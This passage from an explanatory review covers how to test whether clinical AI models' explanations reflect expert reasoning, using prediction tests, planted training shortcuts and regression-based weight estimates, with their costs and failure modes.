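Here xᵢᴬ and xᵢᴮ are the two patients' values on factor i, and wᵢ is the factor's used weight. Suppose lactate has a weight of 1 and heart rate 0.5, patient A is one unit higher on lactate, and patient B is one unit higher on heart rate. The log-odds are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the physician should pick A as the sicker patient about 62% of the time. Chandak and colleagues used the same equation, with x set to +1, 0 or −1 depending on whether a recommendation promotes a value, doesn't affect it or violates it.

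In the simplest version, the patients differ in only one respect. *Program on high value cost-conscious education in intensive care* gave trainee doctors 23 written cases in which a single factor changed from one to the next. This directly checks a claim such as "the fever made no difference". However, doctors who notice the change may respond to it because they think they are supposed to. Putting other cases in between makes the change harder to spot.

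### Predicting what the model will do

Experts can also test an explanation by using it to predict the model's output. Suppose a model rates a patient as high-risk and its explanation cites a fast heart rate. The evaluator asks physicians how the model would rate the patient if the heart rate were normal, then makes that change and runs the model to check their predictions. The physicians have to work out what the explanation implies, but they don't have to know anything about their own reasoning.

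*ExSum* (2022) gives a reason to test explanations on new cases. When people say that a model relies on a hospital's watermark, they mean that it will probably do so in any image with that watermark, not just in the one they have looked at. Their claim is therefore a prediction about other images, and it could turn out to be wrong.

The test needs a comparison group that sees the model's past answers but no explanations, because people can learn a lot from examples alone. It also needs cases in which the model and the physicians respond differently. If the model responds as a physician would in 90 of 100 altered cases, physicians who ignore the explanation and predict their own response will be right 90% of the time. Only the other ten cases can show whether the explanation helped them predict the model's response. An explanation that only sounds like a physician's should lead to poor predictions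 on those ten, even if it scores well for agreement with experts.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can plant a shortcut in a model's training data, as Bang and colleagues did with coloured squares, to measure how often an agreement score misses an unsound model. The other designs don't measure this directly.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this for three tasks: judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. In the bone-age task, they put a hospital tag on the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They trained other models on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background.

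The researchers first checked that the models had learned the shortcut. They took images that a model had placed in other classes, added the tag, and counted how many the model moved to the class associated with that tag. They classed a model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every class and all three shortcuts.

They then ran both kinds of model on images with the tag and compared the heat maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The figures are similarity scores, where 1 means identical and two unrelated images score close to 0.

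| Heat-map method | Bone age, model uses tag | Bone age, normal model | Dog breeds, model uses tag | Dog breeds, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also seemed to highlight it when the model ignored it. For dog breeds, the maps hardly differed between the two cases, and plain gradients highlighted the tag slightly more in the normal model. An expert who objected to every map that highlighted a tag would have rejected many sound models. No method reliably revealed that a model depended on the blurred background.

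Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without an explanation, the model with a shortcut got a median rating of 4. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, it got a 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. The researchers conclude that the explanations were ineffective for these people, which is right if the aim is to get a faulty model rejected. But with two of the three kinds, they rated the shortcut model below the normal model, which got a 4. Among people who had been warned, only those who used TCAV, the method that tests for named concepts, rejected the shortcut model, with a median rating of 2. They gave the normal model only a 3.

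*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) countered that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposed a measure for comparing all types of explanation. Even so, an agreement score can't be better at finding shortcuts than the explanations it is based on.

Later experiments varied how much the model relied on the shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) made a planted shortcut more and more common in the training data, so that the models relied less and less on the real content of the images. Scores from the paper's own explanation method tracked this decline, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image collections. Three variants of a rival method that also uses human concepts did not track it reliably on both collections, so a method that seems to work on one dataset can fail on another.

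In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested agreement as a measure. Their models had to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs in which a coloured square, the type of background or an overall tint hinted at the answer. Agreement was the share of the heat map that fell on the clothing. Training that penalised heat maps for areas outside the clothing raised agreement by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the hints were random. Training on pictures that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with a smaller gain in agreement. The model with the highest agreement was often not the one whose behaviour had changed most.

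The researchers could tell because they also showed the models the clothing without the hint, and the hint without the clothing. A model that does better with the hint alone than with the clothing alone is relying on the hint, whatever its heat map looks like. Hao and colleagues ran a similar check when they removed sentences from medical questions, but it was less complete because nobody knew in advance which sentences were shortcuts.

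A developer could use planted shortcuts to estimate the likelihood ratio of an agreement score. Suppose it trains 40 sepsis models with a planted shortcut and 40 without, and 12 of the models with a shortcut and 36 of those without pass the comparison with experts. The likelihood ratio for a pass is (36 ÷ 40) ÷ (12 ÷ 40) = 3, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 4.9. Half the shortcuts should be absurd, such as a ward number, and half should be medically plausible, such as an antibiotic order, so that the developer can calculate a separate ratio for each kind.

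Planted shortcuts tend to be simpler and stronger than natural ones, and Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of theirs. A score that fails to detect planted shortcuts is unlikely to do better in a hospital, and even a score that detects them may miss subtler ones.

### What the tests cost and where they fail

Physicians' time is the most obvious cost. When the factors are uncorrelated, the smallest used weight that a regression can detect is roughly:

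1.96 × √((1 − R²) ÷ (n − k − 1))

R² is the share of the variation that the factors explain, n the number of cases and k the number of factors. On Harries's cholesterol task, where the limit was about 0.14, detecting a weight of 0.05 would have required each doctor to judge about 900 patients, which would take 15 hours at a minute per patient. A model can judge 900 patients easily, so its weights will usually be much more precise than those of the experts it is supposed to match.

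With too few cases, estimates of an individual's weights are very unreliable. After 50 dilemmas, Chandak and colleagues could distinguish only 11 of the 25 physicians from someone who gave all four values the same weight. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people had rated chatbots' answers in a median of six conversations each. People differed consistently in what they rewarded, but when the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of the conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

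Combining many experts' judgements provides enough data when each expert judges only a few cases. *Impact of a Cellular Host-Response Sepsis Diagnostic on Clinical Decision Making*, for example, had 100 written cases but gave each clinician only ten. However, the combined weights may not match any individual expert's, and they mix good judges with bad ones. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians classified the same 30 patients, and their agreement with the reference answers ranged from a kappa of 0.15 to 0.93. An evaluator has to decide which clinicians the model should resemble, preferably by checking who predicts outcomes best.

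Written cases can also change how experts judge. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested language models on more than 9,000 written emergency cases and warns that "vignette is not triage". Its cases left out the patient's general appearance, effort of breathing, ability to walk and mental state, as well as anything a companion or ambulance crew might report. These omissions are serious for sepsis. *Use of sepsis-related diagnostic criteria in primary care* surveyed 160 Dutch general practitioners, who considered general appearance and gut feeling most important. Without this information, physicians may rely more on the numbers than they would at the bedside, and the regression will then overstate how much the numbers usually matter to them.

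Varying the factors independently makes this worse, because it produces patients with a high fever, very low blood pressure and a normal pulse, whom a physician may not take seriously. Letting two factors correlate at 0.5 makes the cases more realistic, but it also multiplies the variance of their estimated weights by 1.33, so the evaluator needs about a third more cases for the same precision.

A regression can't find a factor that nobody thought to vary. For text, automatic searches may help find such factors. *UNMASK* (2026) screens candidate cues by looking at examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. If exclamation marks usually go with positive reviews, for instance, it checks whether the model calls negative reviews positive more often when they contain one. It then uses altered texts to test the cues that pass. But such a search only finds cues in the model's input, so it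 can't reveal that physicians were responding to something that wasn't recorded in the chart.

Researchers have to divide images and free text into factors themselves, and the results can depend on how they do it. In the dataset that Chen and colleagues analysed, people said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality before they rated any answers. Those who gave a quality higher priority did not give higher ratings to answers that scored higher on a computed measure of it, with an average effect of 0.00 rating points. They did give higher ratings to answers from chatbots that other participants had rated highly on the same quality, by 0.85 points on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation of priority and of quality. With only the computed measures, the researchers might have concluded that people didn't know what they wanted. Experts may also disagree about the division.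 When physicians independently marked which values each recommendation in Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas promoted or violated, pairs of them agreed 59% of the time.

Finally, outcomes can settle a disagreement only if people agree on what the outcome is. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, intensive-care specialists differed widely in their diagnoses of the same five written cases. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions for the same patients against three official definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. An evaluator can run the comparison under each definition and trust the conclusions that hold under all of them.

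Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas have no correct answer, so the researchers measured how far each physician's priorities lay from those of the other physicians. Most of the models fell within that range, which means their priorities were no more unusual than an individual physician's. But a hospital that relied on one model would apply a single set of priorities to every patient, while priorities vary among its physicians. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither recommendation got more than 70% of the physicians' votes, whereas a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the 50.
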